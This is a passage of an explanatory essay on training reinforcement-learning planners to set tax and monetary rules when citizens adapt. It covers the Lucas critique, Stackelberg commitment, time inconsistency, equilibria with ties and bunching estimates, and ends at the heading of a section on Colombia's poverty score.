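# Reinforcement learning for government policy when citizens adapt to the announced rules

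## Why an announced rule changes the behaviour it was designed for

Governments set tax schedules, benefit formulas and health restrictions, and people plan around them. In recent years researchers have trained learning algorithms to choose such rules. The algorithm, usually called the planner, tests many rules in a simulated society and moves towards those that score best on some measure of how well everyone is doing. Choosing a good rule is difficult because real citizens change their behaviour when they learn what it is.

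A planner might learn a tax schedule from records of what people earned under the old one. The records include plenty of income above £150,000, so a higher rate above that threshold seems likely to raise a lot of revenue. But once the government announces the rate, some of that income shrinks, some is reported in a different year, and some leaves the country.

Something similar happened in Britain, with officials in the planner's place. In 2009 the government announced that the tax rate on income above £150,000 would rise from 40 to 50 per cent in April 2010. *The additional rate of income tax*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, reviews the revenue estimates. If the 300,000 people affected had not changed their behaviour, they would have owed an extra £7.5 billion in 2012–13. Officials assumed that changes in behaviour would reduce this by £4.9 billion,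 to £2.6 billion. After the first tax returns came in, the estimate fell to £0.6 billion. High earners had also brought at least £16 billion of income forward into the last year of the 40 per cent rate, which the original costing had not allowed for.

The £0.6 billion estimate is uncertain. Browne and Phillips reworked the tax authority's calculation with fuller data in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate* (2017) and found margins of error so wide that the 50 per cent rate might have raised or lost substantial sums. A planner with only the old records would still have counted on the full £7.5 billion.

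### Reinforcement learning, and why it needs a simulator

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. At each step the algorithm observes a *state* (for a tax planner, perhaps last year's incomes and current prices), takes an *action* (sets the rate for each income bracket) and receives a *reward*, a number that its designers have defined, such as the rise in some measure of social welfare. Everything outside the algorithm, citizens included, is its *environment*. One complete run from start to finish is an *episode*. In the AI Economist, a tax-setting system that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built and tested, an episode lasts ten simulated tax years. What the algorithm tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards:

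$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Training ends with a *learned policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: for every state $s$, the probability of taking each action $a$.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that economists use "policy" for something a government sets and private people must live with, while RL researchers use it for an algorithm's way of making decisions. "Policy evaluation" also differs, since for economists it means asking how people respond when the government changes something, and for RL researchers it means computing the expected return of a decision procedure, usually with the environment held fixed. That assumption is in doubt when citizens adapt to what the government announces. It helps to use *rule* for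 what the government announces and *policy* for the procedure the planner uses to choose it. A single learned policy can produce a new rule every year as conditions change, and sensible citizens will then try to anticipate the policy as well as obey the rule.

RL training almost always happens in a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. For the board game Go the simulator is exact, and an algorithm can easily play itself millions of times. Companies sometimes have to train without an accurate simulator, as in a pricing project Rawat describes at Tmall, a Chinese online marketplace. The team trained the algorithm on logs of prices that human specialists had set, then let it price goods for live shoppers in trials of 15 to 30 days.

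A government could not experiment with income tax as freely as Zheng and colleagues did in simulation. They used about a billion training samples and deliberately exposed their simulated workers to highly random taxes early on. A real treasury sets its rates about once a year and then waits for data. According to the OBR's *Effect of the additional rate of income tax on receipts*, detailed British income data for 2011–12 came out only in 2014, after the 50 per cent rate had ended. Even then, the data did not settle much about the rate's effect. Receipts from high earners were weak, but banks were struggling and dividends were poor, and nobody could observe a Britain without the 50 per cent rate for comparison. A bad trial rule also takes money from people who never agreed to the trial.

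The planner learns in a simulator, which needs a model of how people behave. If the simulator's builders base that model on records of behaviour under the old rule, it may wrongly predict how people will behave once a new rule is announced.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had run into this problem long before anyone trained a planner. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, directed the argument at the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. Those models had roughly this form:

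$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is whatever the government controls, $\varepsilon_t$ is the random shocks, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters the modeller estimated from past data. To compare two policies, the modeller ran the model with two different paths for $x$ and the same $\theta$.

Lucas objected to holding $\theta$ fixed when the rule changes. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise people's decisions, such as how much of their income households spend and how much firms invest. Those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A new rule changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so $\theta$ changes too. Holding $\theta$ fixed in a simulation amounts to assuming that people don't notice the new rule.

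His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that years of higher inflation tended to be years of lower unemployment. The main forecasting models of the day implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it put up with permanently higher inflation. Lucas sketched an economy in which that inference fails. (He worked with output, which generally rises as unemployment falls.) Each producer sees the price of its own goods but not the general price level. When its price goes up, the producer cannot tell whether demand for its goods has risen, in which case making more will pay, or whether all prices are rising together, in which case it will not. So it makes somewhat more. Added up over all producers, this gives

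$$y_t = y^{*}_t + a\,(p_t - p^{e}_t)$$

where $y$ is output, $y^{*}$ its trend, $p$ the price level and $p^{e}$ the price level people expected, all in logarithms, and $a$ is a positive number. Output beats its trend only when prices come as a surprise.

Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years and everyone expects 2 per cent. In a year when it happens to reach 4 per cent, output is high, so an economist who plots the record sees a stable trade-off between inflation and output. The government then makes 4 per cent the norm. Producers come to expect 4 per cent, the bracket (actual minus expected inflation) goes back to zero, and output returns to trend while inflation stays higher. The economist had measured the slope $a$ correctly, but the constant term of the fitted line included the old expectation of 2 per cent, which the new rule changed. The slope can change too. If the government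 makes the general price level more erratic, producers learn to read less into any one price rise, and $a$ falls.

Lucas asked how much firms would invest in response to a tax credit on new equipment. Standard estimates treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to end next year will move purchases into this year. He calculated that a credit offered for one year, after an average of five years without it, had about four and a half times the effect of the same credit when firms expect it to last. That figure assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic version to lower it. When a planner resets tax rates every year, the effect of this year's rate likewise depends on how people believe future rates will be chosen.

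Lucas's argument rules out comparing lasting rules by using relationships estimated under a different rule, however well those relationships fit the past. It leaves most short-term forecasting alone, and Lucas spoke well of the forecasters' record, though he noted that an openly temporary tax surcharge could change spending habits at once. The argument does not assume that people have perfect foresight, and it does not prove that fixed rules work better than official discretion, a claim Lucas expressly declined to make. Because it is a logical argument, it does not establish in general how much behaviour will change, which has to be estimated from evidence in each case.

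Lucas also thought that an outsider could hope to predict how people would respond to a new rule if the government introduced it openly and people understood it, because the forecaster and the public would then be working from the same rule. Policymakers who want to forecast citizens' reactions, he concluded, "must take the latter into their confidence". A tax schedule that nobody can follow therefore makes taxpayers' responses harder to forecast.

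Lucas claimed little originality, and named Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman among his predecessors. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had made a closely related point in 1944, in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, and had credited much of it to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. Haavelmo gave the example of a car on a flat, dry road, where a driver can chart very accurately how top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The chart is good enough for driving, but it no longer holds once any working part changes, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics still do. Haavelmo called relations that survive such changes *autonomous*, and added that autonomy is a matter of degree, since there may always be a more basic relation underneath.

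Zheng and colleagues say that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because their simulated workers adapt to each new tax schedule. This answers the critique in its narrow form. But the programmers chose the workers' goals and possible actions, and nothing guarantees that these match what real people want or can do once the rule changes.

Government forecasters estimate how people will react to a new rule from their reactions to similar reforms. The OBR's *Costing of high value council tax surcharge* (2026) covers an annual charge on English homes worth more than £2 million, due in 2028. The expected yield for 2028–29 is £605 million if nobody reacts and £400 million after allowing for reactions and losses on other taxes. The OBR based its assumption about house prices bunching just below each threshold on research into stamp duty, a tax on purchases. For house-building,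 it looked at a 2017 Scottish reform that had no visible effect, but assumed a small effect because the English charge is mostly steeper. The costing seems reasonable to me only as a central guess, which is how the OBR treats it, giving it a "high" uncertainty rating.

### Designing rules for people with their own aims

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. The designer usually lacks information that the participants have. A tax authority can see what a surgeon earns but not what the surgeon could earn by working as hard as possible. If it tried to tax ability directly, able people would have an incentive to appear less able. The designer must therefore judge a rule by how people behave under it.

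In optimal taxation, the announced rule is the tax schedule. Higher rates fund more redistribution but weaken the incentive to earn. Economists usually summarise the second effect with the *elasticity of taxable income*, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share people keep of an extra pound rises by one per cent. The 50 per cent rate reduced that share by roughly 17 per cent, so the officially assumed elasticity of 0.35 implied that the taxable income of those affected would fall by about 5.9 per cent.

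The economist Emmanuel Saez turned the trade-off into a formula that is now the standard point of comparison for learned tax schedules. If the government raises the rate slightly on one band of income and nobody reacts, it collects more and can pass the money on to people who need it more, at some cost to those who pay. But people do react, and some of the income disappears along with the tax on it. Under the best schedule, these effects cancel in every band, so no small change would help. Computing that schedule requires the distribution of incomes, the elasticity, and a judgement about how much an extra pound is worth to people at each income level.

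When the only aim is to get the most revenue from the highest earners, the formula shrinks to

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha e}$$

with $\tau$ the best rate, $e$ the elasticity and $\alpha$ a number that is larger when very high incomes are rarer. Browne and Phillips give $\alpha$ as 1.70 for Britain and cite an earlier elasticity estimate of 0.46, which yields a top rate of 56 per cent, counting other taxes on earnings as well as income tax. Their own main estimates of the elasticity run from 0.31 to 0.95 depending on the year and the method. Put those into the same formula and the best rate is anything from 65 per cent down to 38.

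Better data would narrow the range, but the elasticity is not fixed. Browne and Phillips stress that it depends on what else people can do with their income, including which tax shelters the law leaves open. The formula allows for a response, which the old records alone do not, but the government can change the size of that response by reforming the law.

### Working less, relabelling and hiding

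A single elasticity also combines different kinds of behaviour. Some of it is real change, such as working fewer hours, retiring early, emigrating or turning down a promotion. Some is relabelling, where people do the same work but the income appears in another year or under another heading. Some is concealment, where people do not report the income.

People can relabel very large amounts of income between years, as British high earners did when they brought forward £16 billion. Slemrod reports in *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s* that Americans cashed in 96.3 per cent more capital gains in 1986 than in 1985, ahead of a tax rise due in 1987. Taxpayers also held income back when Britain announced that the 50 per cent rate would fall to 45, and the OBR estimated that this deferred around £1.7 billion of tax from 2012–13. Relabelling between categories is less conspicuous.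 As the OBR explains in *Income tax*, a self-employed person who sets up a company can take earnings as profits and dividends, which Britain taxes more lightly than wages.

An essay in the NBER Reporter (2002) ranked the responses to the American tax reforms of the 1980s. Changes in timing and labels were large, while labour supply, saving and investment changed much less. That is one economist's reading, and there are exceptions. *Behavioral Responses to Tax Rates*, a study of the 1986 reform, found that married women's working hours and employment were quite sensitive to tax.

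Whether people respond to a tax by working less or by relabelling their income matters because the remedies differ. If they work less, the country loses what they would have produced, and a lower rate may be the only remedy. If they relabel income, closing the gap between the two tax treatments may do more good than changing the rate. A planner that treated every fall in reported income as lost work would set rates too low and leave the loophole open. Tax records rarely show which response occurred. Slemrod, in *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation*, treats work and avoidance as choices that people make together, and concludes that researchers generally cannot separate the two in data unless they can observe something that affects only the cost of avoidance.

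Concealment is worse for a learning system because it corrupts the data the system learns from. It is also easy to leave out of a simulation. The simulated workers in Zheng and colleagues' study learned on their own to shift income between tax years, but they had no way to hide it, so the training could not have prepared a planner for people who hide income.

Building a rule this way, or judging one, involves a series of tasks in a fairly natural order. The first is to include citizens' responses in the problem by stating it as a leader-follower game, in which the government commits to a rule and citizens react. The next tasks are to measure how people have responded to announced rules in the past, train the planner alongside simulated citizens, and make those citizens resemble real ones. The builder then has to find out how the rule fails when people try to exploit it, test it on real people,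 and plan how to change it once it is in force and behaviour has shifted again. The decision to adopt the rule also depends on who chose the objective, who has the authority to enact the result, and what citizens may inspect and challenge, none of which can be settled by training.

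## Stating the problem so that citizens' responses are part of it

A government announces a tax schedule, and taxpayers then decide how much to earn, when to earn it and how to report it. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets where one firm commits to its output before the others choose theirs. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) gives taxation as a typical case, because the policymaker has to work out how people would best respond to each possible policy before choosing one.

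The problem statement must also specify what each side sees, what it aims to maximise, and what the government can change. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated income tax in which language models play both the planner and 100 workers. At the start of a tax year, the planner can change each of seven bracket rates by up to 20 percentage points. Each worker chooses their hours to maximise their own utility, a number for how well off they are. Workers see their own income before and after tax, the rate they face, some recent history and the rebate that returns the revenue to everyone equally. The planner sees histograms of incomes and utilities, a running average of social welfare and the best tax schedules it has tried. It maximises the sum of workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income so that the poor count for more.

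A real treasury sees reported incomes but has no histogram of citizens' utilities, so a planner trained to rely on one would lack that input once deployed. The weights in the objective are a political choice and cannot be determined by training.

In symbols, write $\rho$ for the rule, $b_i$ for what citizen $i$ does, $b_{-i}$ for what everyone else does, $u_i$ for citizen $i$'s utility and $W$ for social welfare. The planner's problem is

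$$\max_{\rho}\; W(\rho, b_1^{*}, \dots, b_n^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_i^{*} \in \arg\max_{b_i}\; u_i(b_i, b_{-i}^{*}, \rho) \;\text{ for every } i$$

where "arg max" means the set of choices that give the highest value. The planner picks the rule but not the behaviour. Each citizen's behaviour has to be a best response, meaning that no other choice would serve that citizen better given the rule and what the others do.

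### One tax, one citizen

Suppose a single citizen stands for the whole population. At tax rate $t$ the citizen chooses an income $z$ to maximise

$$(1-t)z - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$$

which is take-home pay minus the effort of earning it. The best choice is $z = 1 - t$, so income would be 1 if there were no tax. The elasticity of taxable income is therefore 1, a little above the top of the range that Browne and Phillips estimated for high earners in Britain. The government's payoff is $tz - t^2$, or revenue minus a cost of taxing, such as enforcement, that climbs steeply with the rate.

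A planner whose records all date from before the tax sees an income of 1 and treats it as fixed. It therefore calculates its payoff as $t - t^2$, chooses $t = 0.5$ to maximize it, and expects to get 0.25. The citizen responds by cutting income to 0.5. Revenue and the cost of taxing are then both 0.25, so the planner's actual payoff is 0.

A planner that counts the response puts $1-t$ in place of $z$ before it optimises:

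$$t(1-t) - t^2 = t - 2t^2$$

The best rate is now 0.25, income is 0.75 and the payoff is 0.125. This payoff is half of what the other planner expected, but the government actually receives it.

### The temptation to break the promise

People often commit themselves before the tax is due, for example by training for a profession, signing a contract or building up a business. Suppose the citizen has done this because the government promised a rate of 0.25, so income will be 0.75 whatever the government does next. The government's payoff is now $0.75t - t^2$, and the best rate rises from 0.25 to 0.375, which gives a payoff of about 0.141. The government now gains by breaking its promise, even if it originally meant to keep it.

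A citizen who foresees this will not earn 0.75. Someone who expects a rate of 0.375 earns 0.625, but the government would then prefer 0.3125, so that expectation is also wrong. An expected rate is correct only if the government still wants to charge it once income is fixed. The government's best rate is half of income, $t = z/2$, and the citizen earns $z = 1 - t$. Both hold only at $t = 1/3$, where income is 2/3 and the payoff is 1/9, or about 0.111.

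| Situation | Rate | Income | Government's payoff | Citizen's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner ignores the response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Government promises a rate and keeps to it | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| Government breaks the promise by surprise | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Citizen expects the promise to fail | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

Both sides do worse in the last row than they would if the government could tie its hands.

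Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this problem, now called time inconsistency, is general. They call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. In the example, the consistent rate is 1/3. The rate of 0.25 is better for everyone but inconsistent, because the government would want to abandon it.

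Their proof for two periods turns on one missing term. When the government sets the rate in advance, a small increase changes its payoff by

$$\underbrace{z - 2t}_{\text{income held fixed}} \;-\; \underbrace{t}_{\text{income discouraged}}$$

The last term is the revenue lost because the citizen, expecting a higher rate, earns less. Setting the whole expression to zero, with $z = 1-t$, gives a rate of 0.25. Once the citizen has chosen an income, the last term drops out of the government's calculation. Setting the rest to zero gives a rate of 1/3.

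In this example the government wants revenue and the citizen wants take-home pay, but the same problem can arise without a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says the surprising part of the result is that it holds even in a society of identical households. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, gives an example in which the government cares only about its citizens' welfare. It needs a fixed sum, which it can raise by taxing savings or wages. People decide how much to save in one period and how much to work in the next. If the government can commit to tax rates in advance, it puts the higher rate on whichever shrinks less when taxed. If it can't, it sets the rates in the second period, when the savings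 already exist and cannot shrink, so it would take all of them before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the wage tax has to raise the entire sum and everyone is worse off than under commitment.

Another of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people do build there, the government will find it worth putting up dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build. If the government announces that it won't help, that changes nothing unless people believe it.

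### What commitment requires

In a simulation, the programmer can easily commit the planner to a rule. The planner chooses the rule, the simulated citizens respond, and the programmer computes the score without letting the planner change the rule. A real government can change its rule after citizens respond, unless an institution prevents it.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a breach, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that tax and monetary rules passed by the US Congress should take effect only after two years. In the tax example, a delay long enough for income to adjust removes the temptation. By the time a rate of 0.375 took effect, the citizen would have cut income to 0.625, and the government would get about 0.094 instead of 0.141.

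The Academy's paper describes two other remedies. A government that expects to face the same public for many years may keep its promises because breaking them would damage its reputation. Or it may hand the decision to someone with less reason to break the promise, as New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom did when they gave their central banks more independence. Tax rates are harder to hand over because legislatures closely guard their control over them. In Britain one parliament cannot bind the next, and the 50 per cent tax rate announced in 2009 had been dropped by 2014.

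Committing to a simple fixed rule also has a drawback, because the rule cannot react to a recession or a war. The Academy notes that the resulting swings in output may do more harm than discretion would. The usual answer is to commit to a *contingent* rule, which specifies in advance how rates will change with circumstances. A learned policy can be such a rule. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) interprets Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist this way, with the planner choosing the weights (the adjustable numbers) of a neural network at the start of each episode and the network then producing the tax rates.

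A government that committed to a neural network's weights would keep its flexibility, but citizens would find it hard to know what it had promised. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the leader's advantage depends on the follower observing the commitment. Publishing the weights would not meet this condition in practice, because if the network moved the top tax rate by four points, few taxpayers could tell whether the government had applied its rule or broken it. A published schedule with a short list of conditions for changing it would probably score lower in simulation, but people could hold the government to it.

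### Citizens who look ahead

In Kydland and Prescott's general model, what people do today depends on the whole sequence of government decisions, including future ones. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment in new sources because they expected price controls. A tax on the companies' "excessive" profits could not affect past investment, as its supporters correctly argued, but companies deciding whether to invest again would take it as a sign of what might happen to their future profits.

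So citizens respond to the government's policy as well as to today's rule. Economists can model this with commitment or under discretion, and *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) does both for a planner that sets interest rates. With commitment, the planner accounts for how its decisions shape households' expectations, and households invest with the whole future path of rates in mind. Under discretion, the planner treats its own future behaviour as given and does what is best at each date. The gap between the two results measures how much worse the outcome is without commitment.

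This matters for reinforcement learning because most of its algorithms rest on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which whatever remains of an optimal plan must itself be the best plan from that point on. Garrido-Merchán equates this with subgame perfection, the game theorist's requirement that nobody should want to abandon their strategy part-way through. That requirement excludes any promise the government would later prefer to break. If a planner sets a new rate every year after seeing that year's incomes, and the simulated citizens have learned to anticipate it, ordinary training will tend to lead to 1/3. Kydland and Prescott made the same objection to control theory, the engineering method that economists then used for planning, arguing that planning is "a game against rational economic agents". They also found that officials who re-estimate people's behaviour and re-optimise after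 each change usually end up with a consistent but inferior rule.

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by assuming that citizens are short-sighted. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), the followers care only about their immediate reward, which makes the problem much easier to analyse. But short-sighted taxpayers would not have brought £16 billion of income forward to escape the 50 per cent rate. Mi, Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption for this kind of work in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (2024), where simulated households maximise their total reward over the whole run.

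### Fixed environments and adapting ones

Researchers have set up the planner's training in two ways, and Rawat reviews examples of each. In the first, the planner is the only learner. Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted equations to quarterly American data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a central-bank planner in the economy those equations describe. Rawat reports that their best linear rule cut the bank's loss, a measure of how far it missed its goals, by more than 35 per cent compared with common textbook rules and the Federal Reserve's actual interest rates.

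The fitted equations stay the same whatever the planner tries, which is what Lucas objected to. Hinterlang and Taenzer also tried their rules in eleven other economic models and found inflation and output steadier than under the textbook rules. This gives some protection against results that depend on a single model. How well it meets Lucas's objection depends on whether the households in those models revise their expectations when the rule changes.

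A fixed environment can still work if it includes how the citizen responds to the rule. If it contained the equation $z = 1 - t$, a planner working alone would find the rate of 0.25 by trial and error. The planner that failed had held the citizen's behaviour itself fixed. The equation would no longer hold if the citizen's options changed, for example if there were a new way to avoid the tax.

In the other set-up, the citizens learn too. Agent-based models simulate many individual people or firms, but modellers often write the agents' decision rules by hand, and those rules do not change when policy does. *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with two layers. The government sets tax rates in the outer layer, and simulated households in the inner layer observe the rates and adapt. Citizens also learn in Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist and in Mi and colleagues'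 model.

Letting citizens learn does not by itself make the planner a leader. Evans and colleagues look for a point at which neither side can gain by changing its policy while the other's stays fixed. In the tax example, that point depends on what the citizen's policy contains. If the policy is just an income, holding it fixed brings the planner back to 1/3. If it is a response such as "earn $1-t$", income still changes with the rate, and the planner finds 0.25. Simulated citizens therefore need to see the rule, as they do in ADAGE and in Mi and colleagues' model. They also need practice with many rules, so that they respond sensibly to ones that have never been in force.

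Leaving out the response can even send training in the wrong direction. At a rate of 0.3, with income at 0.7, the part of the derivative that holds income fixed is +0.1, which implies that the rate should rise. Including the response makes the full derivative −0.2, so the rate should fall. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that an update that ignores the leader's influence on how followers respond can, on average, lower the leader's own objective.

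Their remedy is to make the followers' learning part of the leader's environment. In each episode, the followers first adapt to the leader's policy, and a scoring phase follows. A leader with a memory could exploit this by behaving one way while the followers learn and another way during scoring. In the tax example, it could charge nothing until income settled at 1 and then charge 0.5, for a payoff of 0.25. This is the payoff the naive planner expected, but the leader would get it by breaking its promise to the followers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevent this by denying the leader any memory of the learning phase, so that it has to follow the same policy throughout.

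The learning phase also has to be long enough for citizens to adapt to the new rule. Otherwise the planner scores the rule partly on behaviour learned under the previous one. When Karten and colleagues gave their workers a tax year of 8 steps, the planner reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare. With 128 steps it reached 90 per cent, and doubling the year to 256 steps brought no further gain.

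### When there is more than one best response

The formal problem requires each citizen to choose a best response. A citizen may have several, and the planner's payoff can depend heavily on which one they choose.

Suppose the citizen can now set up a tax shelter at a cost of 0.18. Sheltered income is untaxed, so the citizen earns 1 and ends up with $1 - 0.5 - 0.18 = 0.32$. Without the shelter the citizen gets $(1-t)^2/2$, which is also 0.32 when the rate is 0.2. Below that rate the citizen pays the tax, and above it the citizen uses the shelter. The old optimum of 0.25 now yields no revenue and a payoff of −0.0625. The planner does best by raising the rate right up to 0.2, where the citizen is indifferent. At that rate, the planner's payoff is 0.12 if the citizen pays the tax and −0.04 if the citizen uses the shelter.

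In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties between best responses in the leader's favour, and in a *weak* one, against the leader. Most work on algorithms uses the strong version, partly because it is easier to compute. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* points out that the problem is harder when policies are judged by their worst outcome among all the best responses.

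The favourable assumption can be defended because the leader can usually move slightly away from the tie. At a rate of 0.19 the citizen strictly prefers to pay, and the government still gets about 0.118. But the shelter is then only 0.008 worse for the citizen, who has to notice that difference and act on it, and a persuasive accountant might change the citizen's mind. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) has the leader plan for the worst of the followers' nearly best responses. If the planner assumes that people may use the shelter even when it leaves them up to 0.01 worse off, it will set the rate just below 0.188. The government then gets about 0.117, slightly less than at 0.19, but it is protected against a loss if people do respond that way. A government that can also change the law could instead raise the cost of the shelter above about 0.22 and return to the rate of 0.25.

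Ties are a particular concern when the rule includes a lottery, such as a random audit or ticket inspection. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which the leader earns 2 if both sides move at once. The leader can earn 3.5 by committing to a fifty-fifty lottery between its two actions, but only if the follower, who is then indifferent, picks the response the leader prefers. The other response would leave the leader with 1.5. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in games with finitely many actions, if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action or a lottery that relies on such a tie. A planner that recommends a precise audit rate may therefore have chosen the rate at which citizens are indifferent between complying and cheating.

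With many citizens, several outcomes are possible even if nobody is indifferent, because the rule sets up a game among them. Suppose a tax office can audit only a fixed number of firms. Cheating is risky when few firms cheat but fairly safe when most do, so the same audit rule could produce an honest industry or a dishonest one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best commitment when planning for the bad outcome is NP-hard even with two followers, so no known method is fast in every large case.

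In practice, the training run often determines which equilibrium is reached, without anyone choosing it. Rawat notes that the AI Economist and several similar systems end up at whichever equilibrium their starting conditions lead to, and that the researchers did not test whether other starting points would lead elsewhere. Rawat also describes a simulated economy with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a tax-setting government, which had several quite different equilibria once it included foreign trade. Before relying on a learned rule, its builders should at least retrain the simulated citizens under it from many starting points and report the worst result along with the average.

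## Measuring how people respond to announced rules

A planner that knows the citizen will earn $1-t$ at tax rate $t$ can find the best rate with simple algebra. No government has such an equation, so before anyone builds a simulator, analysts have to estimate how people will respond from records of how they responded to other rules.

Past reforms can leave as much doubt about how people respond as Britain's 50 per cent rate did. Economists therefore study thresholds, such as the income at which a higher tax rate begins. People just below and just above a threshold live through the same recession, so a sudden change in the number of people at exactly that point is probably a response to the rule. Experiments can go further because the researcher chooses the rule and decides at random who faces it, but the sums of money involved are usually small.

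### Clusters at tax thresholds

Suppose a country taxes income at 20 per cent up to £50,000 and at 40 per cent above that. Economists call the threshold a *kink*, because a graph of take-home pay against income bends there. Some people who would have earned a little over £50,000 if the 20 per cent rate had continued now stop at £50,000, because they would keep too little of the extra income to justify the work. This clustering is called *bunching*, and economists use its size to estimate the elasticity.

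The standard model assumes that a person facing tax rate $t$ on extra income earns $z = n(1-t)^e$, where $n$ is the person's earning capacity and $e$ the elasticity. Take the most able person who still stops at the threshold $z^{*}$. At the lower rate $t_0$ this person would have earned $z^{*} + \Delta z$, and at the higher rate $t_1$ earns exactly $z^{*}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{z^{*} + \Delta z}{z^{*}} = \left(\frac{1-t_0}{1-t_1}\right)^{e}$$

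Tax returns don't show what someone would have earned under another schedule, so the analyst works out $\Delta z$ by counting the extra people in the cluster. Everyone who would have earned between $z^{*}$ and $z^{*} + \Delta z$ is now there. If there would normally be 1,000 taxpayers for each £1,000 of income in that range, and the cluster contains 2,000 extra people, then $\Delta z$ is £2,000. The left side of the equation is then 1.04, the bracket on the right is 0.8/0.6, and the elasticity is about 0.14.

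Analysts can't observe how many taxpayers would have had each income near the threshold without the kink, because the kink has already changed some people's incomes. They estimate these numbers by drawing a smooth curve through the counts on either side of the threshold. If there would really have been 2,000 taxpayers per £1,000 of income just above the threshold, $\Delta z$ is £1,000 and the elasticity falls to 0.07. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) show that bunching estimates can be very sensitive to such hidden assumptions, and provide estimators that show how the estimate changes with the assumption.

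Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for clusters in American tax returns. He found a clear one at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings, but only among the self-employed. He found another at the income where people begin to owe income tax, and none at the other kinks. A simple model of tax evasion, he found, could account for the self-employed cluster, because people who report their own earnings can choose the most profitable figure without working any more or less.

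The missing clusters might mean that most employees hardly respond to tax, or that they would like to respond but cannot choose their hours or do not know where the threshold is. Kleven and Waseem (2012) point out in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by looking at a kink. A planner needs to know which is right, because employees who cannot respond now may do so once they change jobs or learn the rules.

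Kleven and Waseem used Pakistan's income tax to separate the two. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so crossing a threshold raised the tax on every rupee. Economists call this jump a *notch*. Suppose the rate goes from 10 to 12 per cent at 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns 500,000 takes home 450,000. Someone who earns 505,000 takes home only 444,400, and would have to earn about 511,400 to take home 450,000. However people feel about work, nobody who understands the schedule and can adjust their income should earn between 500,000 and 511,400.

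Kleven and Waseem studied the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan between 2006 and 2008. Large clusters of taxpayers reported incomes below the notches, but many others remained in the ranges above them. About 90 per cent of wage earners in those ranges, and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed, had not responded to the notches. If only one wage earner in ten moved below a notch, the cluster there would have been about ten times larger had everyone been able to move.

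Scaling up the cluster like this gives a lower bound on the elasticity, since people further above the notch gain less by moving and are probably even more likely to stay put. For an upper bound, Kleven and Waseem find the income at which the actual distribution rejoins the smooth curve, which is the highest income from which anyone moved down. Even after these corrections, the elasticities were modest, at about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners.

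Small elasticities can produce large clusters because notches tax income just above the threshold so heavily. In the example, someone whose income rises from 500,000 to 520,000 rupees keeps only 7,600 of the extra 20,000, which amounts to a tax rate of 62 per cent. An analyst who treated the cluster as a reaction to a two-point rise would greatly overestimate how responsive people are. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks, which in effect removed the notches. The clusters at the old notches disappeared, and no statistically significant clusters formed at the new kinks.

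### Colombia's poverty score

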